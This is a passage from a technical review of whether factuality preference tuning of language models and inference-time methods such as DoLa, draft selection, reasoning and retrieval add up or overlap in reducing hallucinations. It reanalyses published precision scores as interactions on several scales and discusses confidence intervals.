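Suppose the reference model considers two answers equally likely, their scores differ by 0.3, and β and γ are both 0.15. Each step then multiplies the odds of the better answer by exp(0.3/0.15), or about 7.4. Either step alone gives the better answer a probability of 7.4/8.4, or 88.1%. Both steps together multiply the odds by about 54.6, which raises the probability to 98.2%.

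| Scale | Neither | Either step alone | Both | Expected without interaction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the better answer | 50.0% | 88.1% | 98.2% | 126.2% | overlap |
| Log-odds of the better answer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | exact addition |
| Probability of the worse answer, by the Bliss rule | 50.0% | 11.9% | 1.8% | 2.8% | mutual reinforcement |

The gains from the two steps add exactly in log-odds, and by the Bliss rule the steps even reinforce each other. In percentage points they seem to overlap severely, because the second step adds 10.1 points instead of 38.1, but adding the full 38.1 would have brought the total to an impossible 126.2%.

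Exact addition of log-odds doesn't show that two methods correct different errors, because here the two steps do the same thing. *The many dimensions of combination therapy* describes a similar case in pharmacology, the "sham experiment", in which a researcher means to add a second drug but accidentally gives more of the first. Some pharmacologists argue that this case shouldn't count as an interaction under a sound definition of the term. Loewe additivity meets this requirement, but Bliss independence doesn't.

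Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe an inference-time step much like the one in the derivation in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. They take the ratio of the tuned model's probability for an answer to the reference model's, and raise it to a power λ. They prove that this is equivalent to training with β/λ instead of β, so λ = 2 corresponds to the worked example. In practice they apply the formula to each next token, which is only an approximation and doubles the time and memory needed. When the language model PaLM 2 judged summaries of Reddit posts, models adjusted this way performed much like models retrained with the corresponding β, even when λ was above 1.

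Applying more of the same correction eventually does harm. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a tuned PaLM 2 had to rewrite arguments about student debt as natural prose without adding anything. With λ close to 0, it added a claim about low-income borrowers. With λ = 2, it kept to the arguments, but with λ = 5 it copied them word for word and became incoherent.

Real methods fit the derivation only loosely. Training doesn't reach the exact optimum, and DoLa never computes the score used in tuning.

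### Why the gains might add up

Tuning and an inference-time method may rely on different signals. Suppose the score used in tuning separates good answers from bad ones on half of the prompts, and the inference-time signal does so on the other half, each as strongly as in the worked example. Either method alone then picks the better answer 88% of the time on its own half and 50% on the other, or 69% overall. Together they reach 88% on all prompts. The gains add up in percentage points, since each method gains 19 alone and the two gain 38 together. In log-odds, overall accuracy is 0.8 for either method and 2.0 for both, which is more than the sum and so looks like mutual reinforcement.

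Averages on any one scale therefore can't establish why gains add up. A list of the prompts each method improved would be more informative. If the signals differ, the lists should differ too. White and colleagues make a similar argument about a trial with severely anaemic children. They thought blood transfusions, protection against bacterial infection and vitamin supplements were unlikely to interact because each addresses a different problem.

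Training may also miss errors that an inference-time method can catch. For example, factuality tuning on biographies did little for medical answers, and vice versa. If this is why the gains add up, the inference-time method should help a tuned model most on topics far from its training data.

A third possible reason is sampling noise. If a tuned model gives the right birth year in 80% of its drafts, comparing drafts can correct some of the errors in the other 20%. The table shows how often a model gives the right year if it writes three independent drafts and uses the majority answer, assuming all wrong drafts give the same year.

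| Neither | Tuning only | Majority vote only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 35.2% | 64.8% | +9.6 |
| 70% | 80% | 78.4% | 89.6% | +1.2 |
| 80% | 90% | 89.6% | 97.2% | −2.4 |

Voting harms the untuned model on the fact in the top row, because the wrong year usually wins. After tuning, the model gives the right year more often than the wrong one, so voting helps. On the fact the model already knew well, the gains overlap. The two methods can therefore complement each other on obscure people and overlap on famous ones, so evaluations need to break down results by how well known the subjects are.

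Greedy decoding is a useful comparison because it removes sampling noise without extra compute. If voting beats ordinary sampling on the tuned model but doesn't beat greedy decoding, voting probably corrected little besides sampling noise.

### Why they might overlap

Both kinds of method draw on the same learned knowledge, and neither can add to it without retrieval. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) divides existing methods into the same two groups and argues that there are fundamental limits to eliminating hallucinations completely. If the gains overlap because of this shared knowledge, both methods should improve answers about the same people, and the remaining errors should mostly concern facts that the model also gets wrong when asked directly.

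There may also be little room left for improvement. A method can't add ten percentage points to a model with a precision of 95%. If this causes the overlap, it should be large in percentage points, small or absent in log-odds, and weaker on harder prompts.

The gains are especially likely to overlap when preference tuning and the inference-time method use the same score. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to answer questions by browsing the web. When a reward model picked the best of 64 drafts, people preferred that draft 68% of the time over an answer from a model trained only by imitation. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model produced answers that people preferred over the imitation-trained model's 58% of the time. Combining the two methods offered little benefit over picking the best draft alone.

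Nakano and colleagues suggest two reasons the gains may overlap. Reinforcement learning and choosing among drafts both optimize for the same reward model, including its mistakes, and reinforcement learning makes the drafts less varied, so there is less to choose from. Their comparisons measured overall preference, not factual precision, but the same could happen in factuality tuning. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, for instance, used their sentence-agreement score both to build ACPO's training pairs and to choose among drafts. Researchers can check whether tuning leaves less to choose from by measuring how much the drafts' scores vary before and after it.

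Tuning may alter the layers that DoLa contrasts or the direction along which ITI shifts activations, so settings chosen on the untuned model may stop working. If so, the methods' gains should return when researchers reselect DoLa's layers or retrain ITI's probes on the tuned model. Researchers who skip this step could mistake the effect of outdated settings for real overlap.

### Claim counts, length and confidence intervals

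Precision can rise just because answers lose detail, which can make a combination of methods look better than it is. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, notes that most studies of ways to reduce hallucination mainly report hallucination rates and do little to test whether answers are still informative.

Researchers should therefore report the numbers of supported and unsupported claims in all four conditions and calculate the interaction for each. They should also report length, because errors become more common later in a biography. If both methods shorten the answers, part of their combined gain may come from stopping earlier. Researchers could test this by cutting the tuned model's ordinary answers to the same length.

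Confidence intervals matter more for an interaction than for a simple gain, because an interaction combines the random error of four scores instead of two. Walter and Belo, and White and colleagues, warn that factorial trials often have too few patients to detect interactions. Tian and colleagues tested biographies of 59 people, and their preprint gives no confidence intervals for its precision scores. If precision had a standard deviation of 15 points across biographies, and the four scores were independent, the 95% interval for the interaction would be about ±8 points. Narrowing it to ±2 would take roughly 860 people. An interval from −8 to +8 includes zero, but it doesn't show that the gains add up, because it also fits an inference-time method that gains 5 points on the untuned model and nothing on the tuned one.

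Unlike medical trials, experiments on language models can put the same prompt through all four conditions. Researchers can calculate the interaction for each person the model writes about and average the results, which usually gives a narrower interval because some people are hard to write about in every condition. The medical questions come six per illness, and answers about the same illness probably share errors, so researchers should treat each illness as one unit. The interval still reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, so researchers should ideally repeat the tuning with several random seeds.

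## What happened when both were applied to the same model?

Two experiments have tested a model before and after factuality tuning, each time with and without an inference-time method. Tian and colleagues combined FactTune with DoLa, which favors tokens that gain probability between an early layer and the last one. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues combined ACPO with a rule for choosing among drafts. A search turned up no other experiments with all four conditions, but it was too narrow to rule them out, particularly for chain-of-verification.

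### DoLa on models tuned with FactTune

In their November 2023 preprint, Tian and colleagues tuned Llama-1 and Llama-2 on pairs of answers ranked by FActScore, a method called FactTune-FS, and ran the tuned models with and without DoLa. Each cell below gives the number of correct and incorrect claims per answer, with precision in parentheses.

| Model and task | SFT only | SFT with DoLa | FactTune-FS | FactTune-FS with DoLa |
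|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.78 / 12.16 (56.8%) | 11.75 / 3.84 (75.4%) | 14.81 / 3.75 (81.2%) | 12.44 / 2.00 (86.4%) |
| Llama-2, biographies | 12.19 / 5.19 (70.1%) | 13.41 / 5.84 (69.6%) | 17.06 / 2.00 (89.5%) | 16.22 / 2.65 (86.5%) |
| Llama-1, medical | 10.75 / 6.31 (63.0%) | 8.03 / 5.91 (57.6%) | 10.88 / 4.50 (70.7%) | 11.47 / 3.75 (76.7%) |
| Llama-2, medical | 11.75 / 6.75 (63.5%) | 9.72 / 4.38 (69.0%) | 12.53 / 3.47 (78.3%) | 12.56 / 3.44 (79.4%) |

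The combination had the highest precision in three of the four rows, so in those rows it met the test for stacking, which is to beat the better single method. In the fourth row, Llama-2's biographies, adding DoLa lowered the tuned model's precision by three points. Tuning alone beat DoLa alone in every row.

The next table compares DoLa's gains before and after tuning, in percentage points. The interaction is the gain after tuning minus the gain before tuning. All figures were calculated from the published precision scores.

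| Model and task | DoLa's gain before tuning | DoLa's gain after tuning | Interaction, points | Interaction, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | +18.6 | +5.2 | −13.4 | −0.46 |
| Llama-2, biographies | −0.5 | −3.0 | −2.5 | −0.26 |
| Llama-1, medical | −5.4 | +6.0 | +11.4 | +0.54 |
| Llama-2, medical | +5.5 | +1.1 | −4.4 | −0.18 |

DoLa did less for the tuned model than for the untuned one in three of the four comparisons. The same is true in log-odds, which allow for a precise model having less room to improve, so a lack of room can't be the whole explanation. On Llama-1's biographies, for example, DoLa cut the share of incorrect claims by 43% before tuning and by 28% after it.

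Llama-1's medical answers are the exception. Nearly half of the +11.4 comes from DoLa making the untuned model worse, and the rest comes from it improving the tuned model by six points.

Tuning raised precision in all four cases, by 8 to 24 points with ordinary decoding and by 10 to 19 points with DoLa. Developers already using DoLa would therefore have gained from tuning, but those with a tuned model couldn't have relied on DoLa to improve it.

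### What DoLa did to the claim counts

On biographies by the tuned Llama-1, DoLa cut incorrect claims from 3.75 to 2.00 per answer, but it also cut correct ones from 14.81 to 12.44, leaving answers with 22% fewer claims. DoLa was somewhat selective, since removing the same number of claims at random would have cut only about 0.8 false ones. But answers still lost an average of 2.37 true claims and 1.75 false ones, which is worthwhile only if a false claim does at least 1.35 times as much harm as a true one does good.

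DoLa had been far more selective on the untuned Llama-1, where it removed about eight incorrect claims and two correct ones per biography. Tuning alone left almost the same number of errors per biography as DoLa alone (3.75 and 3.84). If the two methods had removed errors independently, about 1.2 per biography would have remained with both. The actual figure was 2.00, so they probably removed many of the same errors.

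Adding DoLa to the tuned Llama-2 removed 0.84 correct claims per biography and increased errors by a third. DoLa noticeably improved both counts only on the tuned Llama-1's medical answers, where it added 0.59 correct claims and removed 0.75 incorrect ones. This result is the strongest evidence for combining the two methods, especially because DoLa had removed almost three correct claims per answer from the untuned model on the same task.

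One of the three improvements, in Llama-2's medical answers, was very small. Adding DoLa to the tuned model produced 0.03 more correct claims and 0.03 fewer incorrect claims per answer. Dividing total correct claims by total claims gives a precision of 78.3% without DoLa and 78.5% with it, a smaller gain than the 1.1 points in the published scores. Calculating precision this way for all the results changes the interactions by up to 2.5 points but does not change any of their signs.

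### Are the two mechanisms complementary?

Tian and colleagues call the benefits of preference tuning and DoLa complementary in their introduction, but only possibly complementary in their results section. The results better support the cautious wording, because they show that DoLa can sometimes improve a tuned model but not that it corrects a separate kind of error.

DoLa's effect varied widely across three models built on Llama-2. On biographies, it changed precision by −0.5 points for the SFT model, +5.4 for Llama-2-Chat and −3.0 for FactTune-FS. On medical questions, the changes were +5.5, −5.4 and +1.1, respectively. If DoLa did correct errors that training leaves behind, its effect on trained models should be fairly steady.

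Some of DoLa's gain may also come from its filter, which discards unlikely tokens, rather than from contrasting layers. The preprint doesn't give the sampling temperature for the test answers. If the ordinary answers were sampled at a temperature of 1.0, as the training answers were, the filter alone could have prevented some errors.

That effect can be large. When Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues raised the temperature for untuned Phi-3-mini, the precision of its biographies fell from 43.2% at 0.3 to 38.4% at 0.9 and 33.3% at 1.5. Running DoLa's filter without its layer contrast would show how much of the gain comes from each. Tuning may also make the model's next-token probabilities more concentrated. The filter would then have less to remove, so the gains from tuning and DoLa would overlap.

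It is also unclear whether the team selected DoLa's layers again after tuning, so outdated settings may have held the combination back.

### How much of this could be chance?

The preprint gives no error bars. If DoLa had no effect on tuned models and each result was a coin toss, it would appear to help in at least three of four cases 31% of the time. Finding at least three negative interactions by chance is equally likely.

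The test sets were small, with 59 people and 50 medical conditions, and the published averages suggest that the samples were even smaller. Each count is an average of whole numbers, so one biography for each of 59 people could not give an average of 12.16 incorrect claims, because 717 claims would give 12.15 and 718 would give 12.17. In the first table, 31 of the 32 claim counts match a multiple of 1/32 to two decimal places, and the other, 2.65, is off by 0.01. Only about a third of arbitrary two-decimal numbers would match. The most likely explanation is that each count is an average over 32 answers.

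If precision has a standard deviation of 15 points across answers and the four conditions are independent, 32 answers per condition give a 95% interval of about ±7 points for DoLa's gain on a tuned model and about ±10 for an interaction. On these assumptions, all four gains on tuned models, from −3.0 to +6.0, are compatible with no effect. Two interactions fall just outside ±10, but they have opposite signs. Pairing the answers by prompt would probably narrow the intervals, while errors shared by answers about the same illness would widen them.

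The largest interaction also depends on the untuned Llama-1's biography score, which rose from 56.8% to 69.6% in the conference version, while the tuned model's score stayed at 81.2%. Using the later score would shrink the interaction from −13.4 to −0.6 (slightly positive in log-odds) and move the average across the four rows from −2.2 to +1.0. These new figures mix two test sets, so they aren't proper estimates, but they show that a change in one score can determine whether the gains seem to overlap.

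Amatya and colleagues' results suggest how large a difference must be for a careful test to detect it. They compared tuned models with the untuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on identical prompts, drew 10,000 bootstrap samples (random resamplings of the prompts), and corrected for making several comparisons. One model's seven-point drop in precision on 490 biographies was statistically significant, but its 3.6-point drop on 248 fact-seeking questions was not. By this standard, a few changes of 1 to 6 points on far fewer prompts are very weak evidence.

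Bias in FActScore affects the estimated interaction between tuning and DoLa less than it affects the estimated gain from tuning. If FActScore overrates the tuned model by the same amount with and without DoLa, the bias cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. It won't cancel if DoLa changes the features that FActScore overrates.

### Choosing among drafts from a tuned model

Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues also used ACPO's agreement score at inference time. The model wrote several drafts, and they returned the one with the highest score, which rewards sentences shared between drafts and penalizes lone ones. They call this atomic self-consistency, although the original method of that name merges recurring claims into a new answer.

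They tested the combination on biographies written by Phi-3-mini. The last column below is an estimate, calculated by multiplying average precision by the average number of claims. It would be exact only if an answer's precision were uncorrelated with its number of claims.

| Phi-3-mini, biographies | Agreement score | Precision | Claims | Supported / unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, single answer | −5.61 | 42.9% | 85.3 | 36.6 / 48.7 |
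| Untuned, best draft | 4.10 | 45.7% | 84.5 | 38.6 / 45.9 |
| ACPO, single answer | 1.27 | 51.8% | 67.1 | 34.8 / 32.3 |
| ACPO, best draft | 7.97 | 54.0% | 70.7 | 38.2 / 32.5 |
| Second round of ACPO, single answer | 2.30 | 48.2% | 80.5 | 38.8 / 41.7 |
| Second round of ACPO, best draft | 10.83 | 51.8% | 93.4 | 48.4 / 45.0 |

Choosing the best draft raised precision by 2.8 points before tuning and by 2.2 points after one round. Tuning alone added 8.9 points, so the separate gains sum to 11.7 points. Using both added 11.1, an interaction of −0.6 points, or −0.03 in log-odds.

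The gains nearly add up even though both methods use the same score. This is possible because two steps that favor the same score can act like one stronger step, and in the idealized case their effects add exactly in log-odds. Between 43% and 54% precision, log-odds and percentage points are almost proportional, so the gains should add on both scales. Near-addition therefore shows only that selecting by the score could still raise precision after one round of tuning, not that tuning and selection correct different errors. In the WebGPT experiment, by contrast, tuning added little to choosing drafts with the same reward model, but the judges there compared answers by overall preference, not precision.

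### Selection did a different job after tuning

The two methods' gains in precision nearly added up, but selection improved the answers differently after tuning. Before tuning, the best draft had about 2.8 fewer unsupported claims than the single answer and 2.0 more supported ones. After tuning, it had 3.4 more supported claims but about as many unsupported ones, so selection raised precision only by adding detail.

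The likely reason is that the agreement score is a sum over sentences. The untuned model's single answers averaged −5.61, meaning they contained more lone sentences than shared ones, so an extra sentence tended to lower a draft's score. After tuning, the average was positive, and the same selection rule favored longer drafts because an extra sentence tended to raise the score. After the second round of training, when the average was higher still, the best draft had 13 more claims than the single answer.

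Selection raised the agreement score by 9.7 points before tuning and by 6.7 points after it. A smaller gain would be expected if the tuned model's drafts are more alike, because selection would have less variety to choose from.

A high agreement score was a poor guide to precision when comparing the two methods. The untuned model's highest-scoring draft scored 4.10, against 1.27 for the tuned model's single answer, but its precision was six points lower. That draft may have scored well partly because some false sentences recurred by chance, whereas training averages over thousands of questions. Training may also have changed something that the score doesn't measure.

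The single answers in this comparison came from greedy decoding, but selection has to sample to get varied drafts, and sampling often makes answers less accurate. Untuned Phi-3 averaged 41.7% when sampled at its default temperature of 0.6, compared with 42.9% for greedy decoding. If the drafts were also sampled at that temperature, which the paper doesn't specify, selection improved on the average draft by 4.0 points, but 1.2 of those points only made up for the loss from sampling. There is no average for sampled drafts from the tuned model, so we can't tell whether selection worked equally well on both sets of drafts.

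Sampling answers instead of decoding greedily can reduce accuracy by more than selecting among the samples restores. Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Factuality via Activation-Based Confidence Calibration and Guided Decoding*, had three Llama models write four short answers to each question and returned the one a trained classifier was most confident in. On four ordinary question sets, this was 4 to 14 points less accurate than greedy decoding for all three models. It beat greedy decoding only on TruthfulQA. Experiments that combine selection with tuning should therefore report the quality of both an average draft and the greedy answer.

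The two methods also need computation at different times. For ACPO, Phi-3 wrote about 63,000 answers, and training took roughly an hour on four high-end graphics processors. Selection requires no computation in advance but needs several drafts for every question. With 30 drafts per question, it would generate as much text as ACPO's training set after about 2,100 questions. If a developer can use only one of the two, the tuned model is therefore the better choice for any heavily used system, and it was also more precise on this test.

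### A second round of training

Since selection still helped the tuned model, Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues hoped that another round of ACPO would give the model that gain without selection. The model would generate new drafts, and DPO would train it to favor the better ones. If this had worked, the second-round model's single answers would have approached the 54.0% that the first-round model reached with selection.

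Instead, precision fell to 48.2%, and selection raised it only to 51.8%, the same level as the first-round model's single answers. The team attributes the drop to overfitting, which is supported by the fact that the first round had already gone through its training pairs 25 times. The model may also have learned to repeat its own mistakes more consistently.

The second-round model wrote more, and with selection its biographies contained about 48 supported claims, the most in the table. But compared with the first-round model's best drafts, they had about 10 more supported claims and 12 more unsupported ones, so more than half of the extra claims were unsupported.

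Selection added 3.6 points after the second round and 2.2 after the first. This may be because a weaker tuned model leaves more errors for selection to correct. If so, the size of the interaction depends on how well the model was tuned, and an experiment with a poorly trained model could make the two methods look more complementary than they are.

The experiment covers one small model and one task. The team also applied ACPO to Llama-3-8B and tested both models on LongFact, but they didn't report results for ACPO combined with selection on Llama-3-8B or on LongFact. Llama-3 would have been a useful contrast because ACPO made its answers longer, not shorter. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these scores. Even with 200 biographies per condition and the same 15-point standard deviation, the interval for the interaction would be about ±4 points, wide enough to include both complete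 overlap and a substantial positive interaction.

### Experiments that come close

Tian and colleagues left several informative combinations untested. They applied ITI, which shifts activations in a "truthful" direction, only to the SFT models, where it was more dependable than DoLa. They used FActScore labels both to find ITI's direction and to build FactTune-FS's preference pairs, so adding ITI to the tuned models would have shown whether a developer can benefit from using the same labels twice.

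The FactTune experiments also didn't add DoLa to models tuned on their own confidence (FactTune-MC). They covered Llama-2-Chat alone, with DoLa, and with factuality tuning, but not with both methods together. In the preprint, FactTune-FS raised Llama-2-Chat's precision from 74.8% to 83.1% on biographies and from 63.6% to 68.2% on medical questions.

Many other studies apply inference-time methods to models whose training after pre-training did not target factuality. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024), for instance, tests a steering method on Alpaca, Vicuna and LLaMA-2-Chat. Gains on these models show that steering can still work after further training, but not how much of the gain would remain after training that targets the same errors.

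Steering results may also be hard to carry over from one model to another. Liu and colleagues found that ITI's effect on the combined TruthfulQA score for truthful and informative answers depended on both the model and the answers used to find the direction:

| Model | Change with incorrect answers sampled from models | Change with human-written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −0.5 | −4.0 |
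| Llama-2-13B | +2.6 | +8.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | +3.4 | −15.4 |

For Llama-3-8B, even whether the effect was positive or negative depended on the training answers. If ITI were found to be less useful after factuality tuning, researchers would need to rule out this sensitivity before attributing the drop to overlap between the two methods. However, these were short answers, and none of the models had gone through factuality tuning.

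Liu and colleagues also tested their own method, CoDec, which combines a token's probability with a confidence estimate from the model's internal activations. It raised the TruthfulQA score by 11 to 14 points but slightly lowered accuracy on science questions for two of the three models. They suspect those models lacked the necessary knowledge. If a factuality-tuned model's remaining errors are mostly about facts it never learned, methods like CoDec would correct few of them.

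Cheng and colleagues tested integrative decoding, which merges several drafts one token at a time, only on instruction-tuned models. Their data give a slight reason to doubt that it would help less after tuning with ACPO, even though the tuned model's drafts already agree more. Of the six models they compared, Gemma-2 had the drafts that agreed most, and integrative decoding raised its share of correct achievements by 15.2 points, nearly the largest gain. Llama-2's drafts agreed less than those of four other models, and its gain was the smallest, at 1.1 points. This evidence is weak because it covers only six models, which differ in many other ways.

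They also found that the gains tended to grow with model size, in tests that included Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters. Both experiments that combined tuning with an inference-time method used models of about 4 to 7 billion parameters, so they may underestimate how much draft-based methods could add to larger tuned models.

### Training runs and newer models

Neither team reports repeated training runs, so it is unclear whether another run would give the same interaction. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once and acknowledge this as a limitation of their study.

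Their results also suggest that repeating these experiments on a more recent model may show little gain from tuning. They retrained five factuality methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though not FactTune or ACPO, and found almost no significant improvement over the untuned model. The final training stage, whether preference tuning or reinforcement learning, changed precision on long answers by less than three points compared with the supervised stage before it.

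One of the five, FAITH, includes a step at inference time. A separate estimator predicts whether the model knows the answer, and the prediction goes into the prompt. The resulting biographies averaged 0.6 claims. Because the model used that step throughout the long-answer tests, its scores reflect the training and the prompt together.

When the separate gains are small, any overlap between them is also small and hard to measure. Cheng and colleagues found that DoLa changed the LongFact precision of instruction-tuned models by at most half a point. If DoLa added 0.5 points to an untuned model and nothing to a tuned one, the overlap would be complete, but the interaction would be only −0.5 points. Estimating that interaction with a 95% interval of ±0.5 points would take about 14,000 prompts, assuming a standard deviation of 15 points and independent conditions. Using the same prompts in all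 four conditions would reduce that number, but overlap would be much easier to detect with a method that has a larger effect on the untuned model, such as integrative decoding.

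## Do retrieval and reasoning before answering add to the gains from training?

Deployed chatbots commonly use retrieval and reasoning. In retrieval, a search step adds relevant documents to the prompt, so the model can state facts it never learned. Retrieval can change accuracy far more than DoLa does, which makes any overlap with the gains from training easier to measure. In reasoning, the model writes out intermediate thoughts before its answer. Reasoning is harder to classify as an inference-time method because developers train models to do it, often with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

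### Existing reasoning models made more errors

Chen and colleagues compared two reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of long-answer questions. The reasoning models were more prone to factual errors, although thinking before answering might be expected to help a model catch some of its own mistakes. The table gives averages over the six sets. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the reasoning model's answer.

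| Model | Precision | Detail | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |

Both reasoning models had lower precision on all six sets. QwQ gave more detail, but R1 gave less. On LongFact, QwQ's figures imply about nine more supported claims per answer than Qwen 2.5, and about twenty more unsupported ones. The judge still preferred the reasoning models' answers, so a reader who goes by overall impression might not notice the errors.

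These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Chen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning models' extra training concentrated on logic and neglected facts. If so, the training caused the harm, and thinking before answering might still help. Testing this would require running the same model with reasoning on and off.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found a similar pattern on three tests with short answers or true/false judgments. The models they compared included the same two pairs and smaller models trained to imitate R1's reasoning. They examined 200 questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not, and traced most of R1's errors to a false step in its reasoning. Because they picked only questions on which R1 did worse, the sample doesn't show how often reasoning corrected an error.

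Li and Ng blame rewards that depend only on the final answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In their simplified analysis, the training signal is zero for every wrong attempt, and its standard deviation is √((1 − p)/p) times its average. When p = 0.01, the standard deviation is about ten times the average, so training is very noisy. A model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no signal. This explains well why such training may fail to remove an error, but it explains less well why the training would add errors. For that, Li and Ng point to the varied guessing that a model needs to find rewarded answers.

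### Training the reasoning itself

Li and Ng address this by rewarding each sentence of the reasoning. A verifier compares the sentence with reference documents and gives it +1 if they support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The method adds the average of these scores to the reward for the final answer. It then adjusts the training signal sentence by sentence, so a supported sentence becomes more likely even when the final answer is wrong.

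For example, a model asked where the director of *Lady Bird* was born might reason that Greta Gerwig directed it and that she was born in London. Training would reinforce the first statement, which is true, and discourage the second, which is false. Li and Ng report fewer hallucinations and better mathematical reasoning in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. However, their reward requires a known final answer for each training question, which a biography doesn't have.

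Chen and colleagues used a factuality reward to train a model that reasons before giving long answers. They compared it with the original model, which answered directly, so the gain in precision combines the effects of reasoning and training. The reward also changed how the model reasoned. Its reasoning and answers both lengthened quickly early in training, then levelled off. The common reasoning strategies, as classified by another model, included summarizing, defining and comparing, whereas reasoning about mathematics relies more on calculation and backtracking.

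Amatya and colleagues retrained two methods that work on a model's reasoning, with discouraging results. KnowRL, which adds a factuality reward for the reasoning on short questions, lowered the precision of Llama-3.1-8B's biographies from 35.1% to 28.1%. A shortened version of Chen and colleagues' training made the model guess much more often on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The share of questions it declined fell from 81% to 41%, and the share it got wrong rose from 15% to 53%. This may be because a reward for supported claims gives a model little incentive to decline a question, though the full-length training might have a different effect.

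### Labelling which thoughts to trust

A reasoning model can consider a doubtful fact without putting it in the answer. *Only Say What You Know*, from May 2026, trains models to do this with a method called calibration-aware generation.

To build the training data, a reasoning model first writes its thoughts and an answer to each of about 5,000 questions. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step against web search results and scores the step by the share of its claims that the results support. A step with three supported claims out of four scores 0.75, so it is labeled "reliable" if the threshold is 0.7. GPT-5 then revises the answer by removing or softening whatever came from unreliable steps, without adding facts. In a check of 1,000 answers, the revision raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%.

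The model then learns by supervised fine-tuning to write the reasoning r with its labels c, followed by the revised answer ỹ. For a question x, the loss is

L = −average of [ log π(r, c | x) + log π(ỹ | x, r, c) ]

Smaller models get a further stage called distillation. They write their own labelled reasoning and answers, and training moves their next-token probabilities closer to those of a larger model that has learned the method.

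Calibration-aware generation is therefore a training method that uses no preference pairs, but it teaches the model a procedure to carry out whenever it answers. The model labels its own thoughts and writes the answer in a single pass, without a search or a second model.

The table shows F1@K, which combines precision and recall, averaged over five sets of long-answer questions. The team compared the method with two kinds of reinforcement learning. One based its reward on VeriScore's checks of the claims in an answer, and the other used the all-or-nothing reward, which an answer earns only if retrieved documents don't contradict it.

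| Model | Original | RL, VeriScore | RL, all-or-nothing | Labelled reasoning | With distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | – |

Before distillation, the method beat the better reinforcement-learning baseline by 3 to 4 points for every model. A version that learned to refuse doubtful questions did far worse than the original, because a refusal scores zero on recall.

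Training Qwen3-14B to write labels while keeping its original answers as training targets raised its average only from 67.5 to 68.0. Training on revised answers without labels gave 69.7, and using both gave 73.1. The labels also affect the trained models' answers. Changing "unreliable" labels to "reliable" partway through made the answers longer, and the reverse change made them shorter.

The lead over reinforcement learning calls for some caution because GPT-5 both revised the training answers and served as the judge inside VeriScore in the final tests. F1@K also doesn't count supported claims beyond K. The Qwen models' final answers became 56% to 63% shorter, so they may have lost true claims that the score didn't include.

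### Do trained models still gain from retrieval?

Factuality tuning mostly changes what a model states from memory. It can't teach the model the birth year of an obscure actress, but it can make the model leave the year out instead of guessing. Retrieval can supply the year. Because the two approaches work differently, one might expect their gains to add up.

But training and retrieval would both remove the same false claim, the guessed year. Their gains in precision should therefore overlap when the search succeeds, even though retrieval also adds detail. Training should matter more when the documents lack the needed fact and the model must either guess or say less.

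*Only Say What You Know* also tests all four conditions, but with supervised training on labelled reasoning instead of preference tuning. The scores are again F1@K. The interaction, calculated here from the published scores, is retrieval's gain after training minus its gain before training.

| Model and test | Neither | Training only | Retrieval only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
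| Qwen3-8B, biographies | 39.9 | 49.7 | 84.4 | 86.5 | −7.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, biographies | 43.5 | 54.7 | 87.6 | 89.9 | −9.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biographies | 48.2 | 61.1 | 81.3 | 88.3 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, FAVA | 71.2 | 73.4 | 73.2 | 76.4 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, FAVA | 70.7 | 76.6 | 81.8 | 85.0 | −2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, FAVA | 64.6 | 77.0 | 69.0 | 81.2 | −0.2 |

Combining training with retrieval beat the better of the two alone in all six rows, so each adds to the other's gains. On top of retrieval, training added 2 to 7 points on biographies and 3 to 12 on FAVA.

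On biographies, where retrieval helped most, the gains from training overlapped with those from retrieval and reasoning, partly because scores in the eighties leave less room for improvement. In log-odds, the interaction on biographies is −0.23 for both Qwen models and +0.03 for Llama, so the Qwen models' overlap is modest and Llama's disappears. On FAVA, the gains roughly added up. Distillation made Qwen3-8B's interactions more favorable, at −5.9 points on biographies and +4.3 points on FAVA.

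It is clearer that retrieval helps than how much it helps. VeriScore, like retrieval, relies on web search, so a model that copies from pages similar to the ones it finds will score well even if those pages are wrong. We also can't tell from F1@K whether retrieval and training removed the same false claims.

### When a document contradicts the model's memory

Retrieval helps only if the model uses the retrieved documents. A method that strengthens a model's reliance on what it has learned could stop it from using a correction in those documents. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, using five inference-time methods on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-chat.

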